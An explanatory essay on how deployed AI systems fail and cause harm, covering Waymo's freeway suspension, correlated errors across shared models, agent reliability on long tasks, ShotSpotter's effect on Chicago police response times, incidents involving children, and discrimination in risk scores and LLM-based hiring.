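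California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that another car had appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide and said that nobody had been hurt. Waymo also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one of which concerned closed lanes. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

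The company's overall record is good. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

These are the company's own figures, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that in Austin, the fourth city in the study, Waymo's rate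 was higher than the human one. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer crashes with injuries in Austin. Both results could be correct, since the institute counted all crashes that would normally be reported to the police, not only those with injuries, and its data end in 2024.

The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes.

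Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars haven't driven enough freeway miles for a statistical one, so none of this shows how safe the cars are on freeways. The entries into closed lanes would barely affect the figures anyway, because an entry that injures nobody isn't an injury crash.

So the cars probably reduce the average risk on city streets, but they add a kind of failure that human drivers don't produce. People drive into closed lanes too, but seven unrelated drivers would be very unlikely to do it in one area on one day for the same reason. California's order fits this evidence fairly well because it stops the driving for which nobody has measured a benefit and lets the city service continue.

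### Failures that happen together

The seven cars are an example of correlated failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component. Different companies' products can also fail together if they all use the same underlying model.

Suppose 500 companies run customer service chatbots on the same model, and each chatbot handles 200 requests a day. An update to the model makes it mishandle one request in 200. Each company sees about one extra mistake a day, which it could easily overlook, but customers across all the companies experience about 500 extra mistakes a day.

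Sharing a model also changes who gets hurt. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 1% of good applicants and their errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse a given good applicant is one in a million. If they use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in a hundred. Each lender's test results and the total number of wrong refusals would be the same in both cases, but with a shared model, an applicant wrongly refused by one lender could not get the loan from the other two.

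Using different models doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the test marks as wrong. Still, asking a second model to check the first is probably less useful than their separate accuracy scores suggest.

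Sharing software also has the advantage that a company can correct a fault in all its cars quickly. In June, Waymo updated every affected car in about two weeks, which is faster than anyone could correct a bad habit in thousands of human drivers.

### AI agents on long tasks

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so they succeed more often than this calculation predicts, but it explains why an agent that does well in a short demonstration can be unreliable over a working day.

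METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, would succeed half the time on software tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a margin of error from just under 2 hours to more than 20. For the model to succeed 80% of the time, the tasks had to be about 27 minutes long. Newer agents can manage longer tasks, but the gap between these two lengths matters for anyone deploying them, because few businesses would accept a process that fails half the time.

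A system can also fail at a task it completed once in testing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gave agents simulated customer service requests and ran each request several times. GPT-4o, now an old model, handled about 61% of requests to a shop correctly on a single attempt, but only about a quarter of them correctly in all eight attempts. If every request had been equally difficult, it would have handled only about 2% correctly all eight times. So the agent was dependable on some requests and poor on others, which the 61% average doesn't show.

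### What testing, monitoring and fallbacks can catch

Testing before deployment works best for faults that are common or that somebody has thought of. It could have caught the Arkansas errors. Before relying on a model's alerts, a hospital can also test the model on its own past patients, as the Michigan researchers did. Hoffmann points out that developers and deployers are much less likely to pay for tests under real conditions, or for audits after deployment, if no law requires them. Hoffmann also notes that researchers are still working on methods for reliably detecting performance problems.

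Monitoring can catch drift and rare cases after they appear, but only if somebody eventually learns the right answer. A hospital finds out which patients had sepsis, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't directly measure how many good applicants it turned away. It can watch for changes in the applications it receives, but those wouldn't show whether its decisions have become worse.

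Waymo's monitoring seems to have worked quickly, since its safety committee met the day after the seven cars entered the closed lanes in May. Fixing a failure is harder than noticing it, because a developer can check that an update handles the closures its cars have already met, but the next closure may have different signs, cones or traffic.

A fallback is what a system does when it can't continue normally, such as stopping or calling for human help. In many designs, it depends on the system recognising the problem. Waymo's June update made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and gave remote staff more ability to assist a car that had entered one. The slowdown doesn't help a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one. The failure on the flooded roads was different, because the cars detected the water but responded inadequately. Handing control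 to a person is also unreliable if that person has less than a second to react.

Keeping the cars off freeways works even for closures that nobody has anticipated, because the cars don't have to recognise anything. But passengers lose the freeway service, along with any safety benefit it might have over human drivers.

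## What goes wrong when a system is used outside its intended context?

An accurate system can still do harm in a setting its developer did not plan for. Someone may apply it to a new task or population, as in ISO's example of face-finding software reused to look for suspects. People it was not built for may use it, as when children talk to a chatbot designed for adults. It may also do its intended job for its intended users but disrupt the setting around it, which is called integration harm. A change in inputs within the intended use, as when the pandemic affected sepsis alerts, is a different problem.

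### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements all count as evidence of that purpose. A company that advertises a chatbot as a homework helper therefore can't easily cite its manual to argue that it never intended children to use it.

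Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside a system's intended purpose that could result from reasonably predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Unlike misuse in Hoffmann's scheme, it does not require bad intentions. A provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Otherwise, the provider could reduce its duties by describing a very narrow purpose.

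Integration harm happens when a system is used for its intended purpose, so the provider can't blame it on misuse. It is hard to predict how the system will affect a workplace or a police force that the provider may know little about.

### The portability trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a "portability trap". Programmers learn to value code that others can reuse, but a model built for one social setting relies on assumptions that may be false in another.

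Suppose a library uses a model to predict which borrowers will return books late, and the model wrongly flags 5% of the punctual ones. The library emails a reminder to everyone flagged, so 50 of every 1,000 punctual borrowers get a message they didn't need. A letting agency then adapts the model to predict which applicants would pay their rent late, and rejects everyone flagged. Even if the model is as accurate as before, the agency turns away 50 of every 1,000 reliable applicants.

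The library could accept a 5% error rate because a mistake did almost no harm. The score at which the model flags someone was set on that assumption, and no accuracy test would reveal it. The agency would have to ask what happens to people the model flags, and whether they can get a mistake corrected.

Selbst and colleagues also describe a "ripple effect trap", in which people overlook how a new technology changes the organisation that adopts it. This trap fits integration harm better, since it can occur without anyone moving the tool to a new task. In one of Hoffmann's examples, an audit found that Amazon's search engine ranked products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones. The search engine apparently worked as intended, promoting popular and relevant products.

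### Scheduling at Starbucks

Hoffmann reports that the Starbucks tool matched shifts to predicted customer traffic, as intended, but often changed them at short notice. The assumption that workers could adapt to whatever hours the shop needed was wrong.

Standard business figures could easily have failed to show the problem. A barista on $10 an hour who works 32 hours one week and 16 the next earns $320 and then $160, while the rent stays the same. The company pays the same total wages as it would for a steady 24 hours a week. A more accurate forecast could make these swings in pay worse, because shifts would follow customer numbers more closely.

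The workers could have noticed the problem first, and their managers soon afterwards. Head office could have used the schedules it already had to measure how much each person's hours changed from week to week. The software's developer could also have foreseen the problem, because it would arise in almost any shop that pays by the hour. A limit on weekly changes or a minimum notice period would have reduced both the harm and the savings.

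### ShotSpotter in Chicago

ShotSpotter detects gunfire with microphones on buildings and streetlights. Software classifies and locates the sounds, a human reviewer at the company checks for false alarms, and the police then send officers. The main argument for it is that residents report little of the gunfire they hear, about 12% by one estimate. Chicago installed it in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018, starting where gun violence was worst.

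Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, studied how this affected other emergency calls. They compared changes in districts with and without the system, which was possible because districts received it at different times and some never did. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%. In a 2024 draft of the paper, which covers all the most urgent calls, the delays are about one minute for dispatch and two minutes for arrival.

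According to the draft, ShotSpotter led to about 70 dispatches a day, roughly doubling the number of gunfire reports that needed a rapid response. Each dispatch took about 20 minutes on the scene and usually involved about three officers, for a total of roughly 75 officer-hours a day. The alerts had the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls, and the same officers answered both.

Topper and Ferrazares found that the delays were worse when fewer officers were on duty, as would be expected if a shortage of officers caused them. Dispatch times rose by 27% on days when a district had fewer officer-hours than its median, and by 14% on other days. Each extra alert in a district was also associated with a 6-second increase in that day's average dispatch time. The result for arrival times is less certain, because about 45% of arrival times were missing from the records.

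The city wrongly assumed that officers had time to spare. ShotSpotter's maker had no obvious way to see this, but the city did, since its own records showed when each call came in and when an officer set off. Topper and Ferrazares obtained those records through freedom of information requests. But the delays took several months to appear, so a short trial might have missed them.

The city's inspector general examined a different question in 2021: how often the system's alerts led to evidence of a gun-related crime. According to PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*, the office found such evidence in only about 9% of some 50,000 alerts for probable gunshots. It also criticised police record-keeping. The other 91% were not necessarily false alarms, because a shot can leave no evidence. If many were, the case would be partly an AI failure in Hoffmann's scheme as well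 as integration harm, though the other callers would have waited just as long.

Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* finds that emergency response times fell between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period in 2025, by 2.36 minutes in areas that had had sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The larger drop in areas that had had sensors is what one would expect if the alerts had been causing delays, but it is weak evidence on its own. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) quotes the analysis's author, Robert Vargas, as saying it was not meant to "establish definitive causation". SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis has no peer review or statistics, and that its headline numbers don't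 match its own data. Those objections don't apply to Topper and Ferrazares's study, which covers the years when the system was running.

### Were the delays worth it?

ShotSpotter may also have saved lives. Hecke (2026), in *Study*, describes a working paper on more than 41,000 shooting victims in Chicago. Victims just inside the districts with ShotSpotter were less likely to die than those just outside, which would amount to about 49 fewer deaths a year. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers calculate that standard methods would need about 87 years of data to settle the question.

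The paper argues that ShotSpotter was probably worth buying anyway. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the US government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so saving one life a year would cover the cost. The paper estimates a 70% to 99.6% probability that the benefits exceeded the costs. The higher figure assumes that ShotSpotter did not cause more shootings.

This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, but a full comparison would count the people who waited longer for help, some of them also in danger, as well as the price of the contract. Topper and Ferrazares found that police dispatches for medical emergencies were delayed by nearly a minute. Both findings could be right, since police could be reaching shooting victims sooner and other callers later.

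Chicago voters backed a return to gunshot detection in November 2026 (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). On 18 November, the city council gave the city's procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain why none had been awarded (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). A new system would probably cause similar delays if its alerts had the same priority and the city hired no more officers.

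### Incidents involving children

AI systems can harm people their tests may not have represented, such as children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or credibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

After a pilot round, two researchers coded the incidents independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They labeled each incident with at most one harm to an individual child, at most one harm to society, and the single failure mode most directly involved. The failure modes fall into four groups.

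| Group | Incidents | Share | Main failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and context | 779 | 59% | Violation of contextual norms (398); breach of governance rules or regulations (227); overreliance or misleadingly human-like design (146) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Poor robustness or reliability (128); hallucination (47) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

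"Violation of contextual norms" means that a system breaks the expectations of its setting, such as what is suitable for a child's age. In 2023, for example, Snap added a chatbot called My AI to an app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The same answers might have been fine for adults.

The most common harms to individual children were to their dignity and identity (475 incidents), including 316 cases of sexualisation and 131 of sexual exploitation. Psychological harm came next, with 409 incidents. The reports of 112 incidents did not support any category of individual harm.

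Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing a model by itself cannot anticipate the harms most often reported for children. Their counts support this, but they are weaker evidence that developers failed to test for young users, because the researchers did not record whether a product was meant for children or whether anyone had tested it with them. Many of the children also weren't users. In Almendralejo, Spain, for example, students used an app to make fake nudes of female classmates who had never used it.

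The largest failure mode is also very broad. It was the most common one in the cases of sexualisation and exploitation, accounting for 138 of 447, and the problem in those cases is often not an unfamiliar user. The code closest to use outside the intended purpose is "improper or out-of-scope use", which is part of the misuse group. At most 69 of that group's 297 incidents can have this code, because the other 228 were malicious.

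In a random sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement on failure modes was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By convention, firm conclusions require more than 0.80. The coders had particular trouble telling violations of contextual norms from breaches of governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. Each confusion is between two failure modes in the same group, so the group totals are probably more reliable than the counts for single failure modes.

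Recording only one failure mode per incident also leaves out other causes. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders classified this as a reliability failure, but there was also a problem with the deployment, because the school's procedure had no step for a person to confirm the alert before an armed response.

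### When almost any use is allowed

The idea of an intended context is hard to apply to general-purpose models. A company may offer a chatbot for anything from recipes to tax questions and prohibit only a short list of uses. If everything else counts as intended, a hospital that uses an office chatbot to sort patients by urgency is within the intended context unless the terms prohibit medical use.

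The AI Act partly addresses this problem by placing a provider's duties on anyone who changes a general-purpose system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The Act lists emergency triage of patients as a high-risk use, so a hospital that repurposed a general-purpose system for triage would have to meet those duties. The rule works less well when the purpose changes from one conversation to the next, because someone who asks a chatbot about homework and later about chest pain hasn't created a new product.

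It may be more useful to count a use as outside the intended context if nobody has tested the system in similar conditions, even if the terms of use allow it. The conditions matter because chatbots that do well on medical questions by themselves may not help members of the public do well on them, as Bean and colleagues found.

The risk of harm can also depend on how long someone uses a system. Jiao and colleagues describe how a company could turn a general-purpose model that passes standard safety tests into a companion app. A child might become emotionally dependent on the app over several weeks even if every reply complied with the content policy, and tests of single replies would not detect the problem.

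This boundary also has a problem, because somebody has to decide how similar the test conditions must be to the conditions of use. But a deployer can at least ask for the test results, and a developer can widen the context by doing more tests.

### Should developers or deployers be responsible?

One argument for holding developers responsible is that they have the training data and test results, and can fix a fault for all customers at once. A small firm that buys a scheduling tool may have nobody who can evaluate it. Developers also influence how a system is used through their advertising and design. If only deployers were responsible, a developer could sell a product widely and leave customers to discover its limits.

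The argument for holding deployers responsible is that many failed assumptions are about the setting where a system is used. Tests at ShotSpotter's headquarters could not have shown how many officers Chicago had free on a Saturday night. Hoffmann notes that developers struggle to anticipate every use of a model. Holding developers responsible for every use could lead them to withhold useful products or prohibit uses that would be safe with some care. Deployers also decide how many people to hire and how to respond to alerts.

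Jiao and colleagues propose that developers of general-purpose models handle systemic risks, adversarial testing and disclosure, while deployers handle matters such as age checks and emergency procedures. They take this division from earlier governance work because they did not classify their incidents by who developed or deployed the systems.

Some division of this kind seems right, but it should depend on who could have discovered the false assumption most easily. In Chicago, that was the city. The Starbucks case is more evenly balanced, because the company knew its workers' circumstances but the developer could have expected the same problem with many customers. A developer can also write down its assumptions, such as that each alert will take 20 minutes of an officer's time, and the deployer can then check whether it has that time. This doesn't help with assumptions that neither thought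 to write down.

### Use restrictions and impact assessments

Use restrictions, which set out what people may not do with a system, work best when the developer can enforce them or at least notice violations. Jiao and colleagues point out that users can easily get around an age limit that relies on them to state their own age. A contract that bans medical use is more useful for settling who is liable for harm than for stopping a hurried employee from asking a medical question.

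Restrictions on out-of-scope use also do not prevent integration harm when the intended use causes it. Starbucks and Chicago would have complied with any sensible restriction of this kind.

An impact assessment is better suited to these cases because it examines, before deployment, whom a system will affect and how. Hoffmann recommends doing one for each use, with people who understand the system and the setting, and consulting those it would affect. At Starbucks, talking to a few baristas would probably have revealed the problem. Acting on it would have been harder, since an assessment does not by itself force a company to give up savings.

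The AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk systems. This requirement mainly applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers, so a coffee chain would not normally have to do one. A European police force that bought a system like ShotSpotter might have to, because the Act's high-risk uses include dispatching emergency services. It would need to identify the groups the system was likely to affect, including residents near the microphones and people reporting burglaries elsewhere in the district, who are easier to overlook.

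A pilot can replace some of this guesswork with measurements. Durham, North Carolina, tried ShotSpotter for a year across three square miles and had outside researchers evaluate it. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, reports that median police response time fell by 1.2 minutes. The system produced alerts for 26 of 52 serious incidents, while people called 911 about 50 of them. The researchers could not tell whether the system affected gun violence. A city that wants to avoid Chicago's problem would also have to measure how quickly police answer calls unrelated to gunfire, and do so for longer than a few months.

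## How do AI systems produce discriminatory effects?

An AI system can produce discriminatory effects even if it never receives anyone's race or sex. The cause can be the data, the quantity the developer chose to predict, or the way the system's decisions shape later data.

### Data, labels and proxies

The simplest cause is too little data about a group. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), which examines scores for the risk of reoffending, warns that tools developed mainly on White people may work less well for minorities. High average accuracy can hide the problem, as in the earlier example of a system with a 98% average. Collecting more data about the underrepresented group would often help.

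More data does not help if the labels are biased. A label is the answer that a model learns to reproduce, such as whether a recruiter contacted a candidate. If recruiters used to favor men, a model that predicts their choices perfectly will favor men too. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, suggest that something like this happened at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where software recommended women less often than men. The software had learned from the responses of candidates whom recruiters contacted, and recruiters could once see names and photographs.

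Jobindex now hides both, but that removes only the most obvious signs of a person's sex. Other details can act as proxy variables, which correlate with membership of a group and can stand in for it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models anonymised résumés that mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one of similar standing, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college can also signal prestige, but the models were probably inferring race from it, because the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised patterns in the models' internal activity that they had separately linked to race. Proxies can also work against a minority in this way, and removing all of them would remove most of the information in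 a résumé.

### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can also accurately predict a target that is a poor substitute for what matters. The standard example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients at the score where enrolment became automatic.

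The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for Black and White patients, so an audit that only compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. People who had gone without treatment therefore received low scores. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that also predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

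Arrests are a similarly poor substitute for crimes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving more information to a model trained to predict arrests can make it worse at estimating who will offend. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. A model that uses the neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, and so assign a higher risk to the person less likely to offend. The argument assumes that the neighbourhood itself has little effect on offending. Nobody can observe all offences, so the paper tests the argument on simulated ones.

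A system's own decisions can perpetuate an error in its data. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one has 60% of the patrols and therefore 60% of the arrests. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to arrests will keep sending 60% of them there, and each year's arrests will seem to confirm the choice. If the software instead sends 80% of patrols to whichever district had more arrests, that district's share of arrests will rise to 80% with no change in crime. Lending has a less visible version of this problem, since a lender gets no repayment data on the applicants it refuses.

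### Unequal allocation and demeaning representation

These examples concern allocation, meaning who gets a job, a loan, medical help or a visit from the police. A system can also harm a group through the way it portrays its members. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare include an example of each kind of harm: women were less likely to see advertisements for highly paid jobs, and image searches for professions such as chief executive returned fewer women. The translation software that paired "she" with "lazy" is a more plainly demeaning example of portrayal.

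Harms of representation are harder to measure than harms of allocation because there are no refused applicants to count. The right result is also less clear. If few chief executives are women, a representative set of photographs of chief executives will show few women, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a search engine should return that set. Harms of representation can also lead to harms of allocation, since a recruiter who reads a demeaning summary of a candidate may be less likely to offer an interview.

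### The COMPAS dispute

Even for allocation, people disagree about which numbers would show discrimination. US courts use COMPAS, a score made by the company Northpointe, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. The table shows the main results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats medium and high scores as "higher risk".

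| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* disputes this, arguing that those error rates ignore the groups' different rates of reoffending and that the scores are equally accurate for both. The third row supports Northpointe, because a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for defendants in either group.

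ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals. Each side was answering a reasonable question. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely a person with that score is to reoffend. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high-risk score anyway.

Problems with the data don't explain the gap. Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positives, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that the imbalance remained with a stricter cut-off. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building the dataset had raised its two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the third row of the table but has little effect on the first two.

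### Why the error rates differed

Chouldechova explains the dispute with an identity that holds for any system that flags some people as high-risk:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- *FNR*, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the system does not flag.
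- *FPR*, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

The identity follows from counting people. Correctly flagged reoffenders make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that share by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags per correct one, gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false-positive rate.

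Now suppose that a system has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for two groups, but half of the first group reoffends and only 40% of the second does. Their false-positive rates are:

First group: (0.5/0.5) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.65 ≈ 43%

Second group: (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.65 ≈ 29%

In an invented example with 3,000 people in each group, the system wrongly flags 650 of the 1,500 non-reoffenders in the first group and 520 of the 1,800 in the second. The example's reoffending rates, 50% and 40%, are close to those in the data that Chouldechova used, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended.

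So if base rates differ and a flag is equally reliable for both groups, the groups cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate, unless the system's flags are never wrong. Lowering the first group's false-positive rate to 29% while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would mean missing 57% of its reoffenders, compared with 35% in the second group. The system could use a different cut-off for each group, but a flag would then generally mean something different for each. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores without a cut-off.

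ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* tries to avoid the issue of base rates by using likelihood ratios, which divide the share of reoffenders flagged by the share of non-reoffenders flagged. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White defendants. But the identity can be rearranged to give:

(1 − FNR)/FPR = [PPV/(1 − PPV)] × [(1 − p)/p]

If PPV is equal and base rates differ, the likelihood ratios must differ. In the worked example they are 1.5 and 2.25. The response also says that White defendants with a higher score are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with a higher score. ProPublica's figures show the opposite, with 59% of these White defendants reoffending and 63% of these Black defendants.

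### What the identity leaves to judgement

The identity shows that unequal error rates alone don't prove that a score is badly built. But it takes the recorded base rates as given, so it doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. The health-care algorithm predicted costs equally accurately for both races and was still unfair to the sicker patients. Similarly, COMPAS could predict arrests equally accurately for both races and still mispredict crime.

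The identity also doesn't determine which error matters most, which depends partly on what happens to the people flagged. Wrongly keeping someone in jail seriously harms them, whereas wrongly offering someone a place on a support programme mainly wastes money. ProPublica found that the score was right only 61% of the time, and a court could decide that this is too inaccurate to justify detaining anyone.

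### Language models as recruiters

Recent studies have mostly tested language models on hiring, and their results conflict. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on deciding whether to advance candidates to a phone interview. Each model received 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. That gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment on hiring at 108 large US companies.

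Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap between Black and White names. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as unfair because the candidates were equally qualified.

A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap, at 3 points, but it treated the two candidates differently in 3,643 pairs, or about 15%. Although most of these differences cancelled out in the average, a candidate could still lose an interview because of their name.

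Karvonen and Marks found that gaps in interview rates can depend on details that a simple test leaves out. The gaps almost disappeared when they told models to avoid bias and gave them little context. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the company's statements about diversity, which the researchers suspected were responsible, made little difference.

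*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) found a gap in the other direction, favoring men, when models estimated salaries. The study used twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

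Besides names and pronouns, the male and female versions differed in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test with the same descriptive words for both, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. The models also described women as warmer and less assertive in their written recommendations, though this mostly followed the descriptive words in the versions they were given.

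These results are compatible, because a model could favour women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them. The results also vary with the wording of the job advert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that adverts with stereotypically masculine wording lowered women's scores. The effect size was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison goes the same way. Coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-White candidates much more, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76. However, the main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which most real applications don't include.

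Overall results for "women" or "Black candidates" can also hide differences between people who belong to both groups and people who belong to only one. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower ones to Black men.

### Evidence from real recruitment

Kaya and Bogers studied a candidate recommendation system in use at Jobindex, examining 58,765 vacancies that its recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. They divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal chances. The ratio was 0.70 for the software's top recommendations, 0.81 for candidates whom recruiters contacted without using the recommendations, and 0.85 when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people themselves.

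Recruiters chose when to use the software, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may partly reflect the kinds of vacancy they used it for. The ratios also compare all the men and women in the database, who may differ in qualifications and in the jobs they want, so a ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination. Still, if the software's top choices had been contacted automatically, women would probably have received a smaller share of the invitations.

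The main US lawsuit over automated hiring concerns Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, according to Gao and colleagues. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, first sued in 2023. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports Mobley's claim that the software blocked his applications for more than 100 jobs before employers could consider them.

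In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, a position the judge called "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether the software discriminated. The experiments on language models can't show whether it did either, because they did not test Workday's product.

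### When AI makes discrimination worse

An algorithm that exactly copied a biased recruiter's decisions about the same applicants would repeat discrimination without amplifying it. An algorithm amplifies discrimination if it widens the gap between groups or applies the same gap to more people. If the gap in interview rates is 2.12 percentage points, applicants from the disadvantaged group lose about 212 interviews when a system screens 10,000 of them and about 21,200 when it screens a million, although each applicant's risk is the same.

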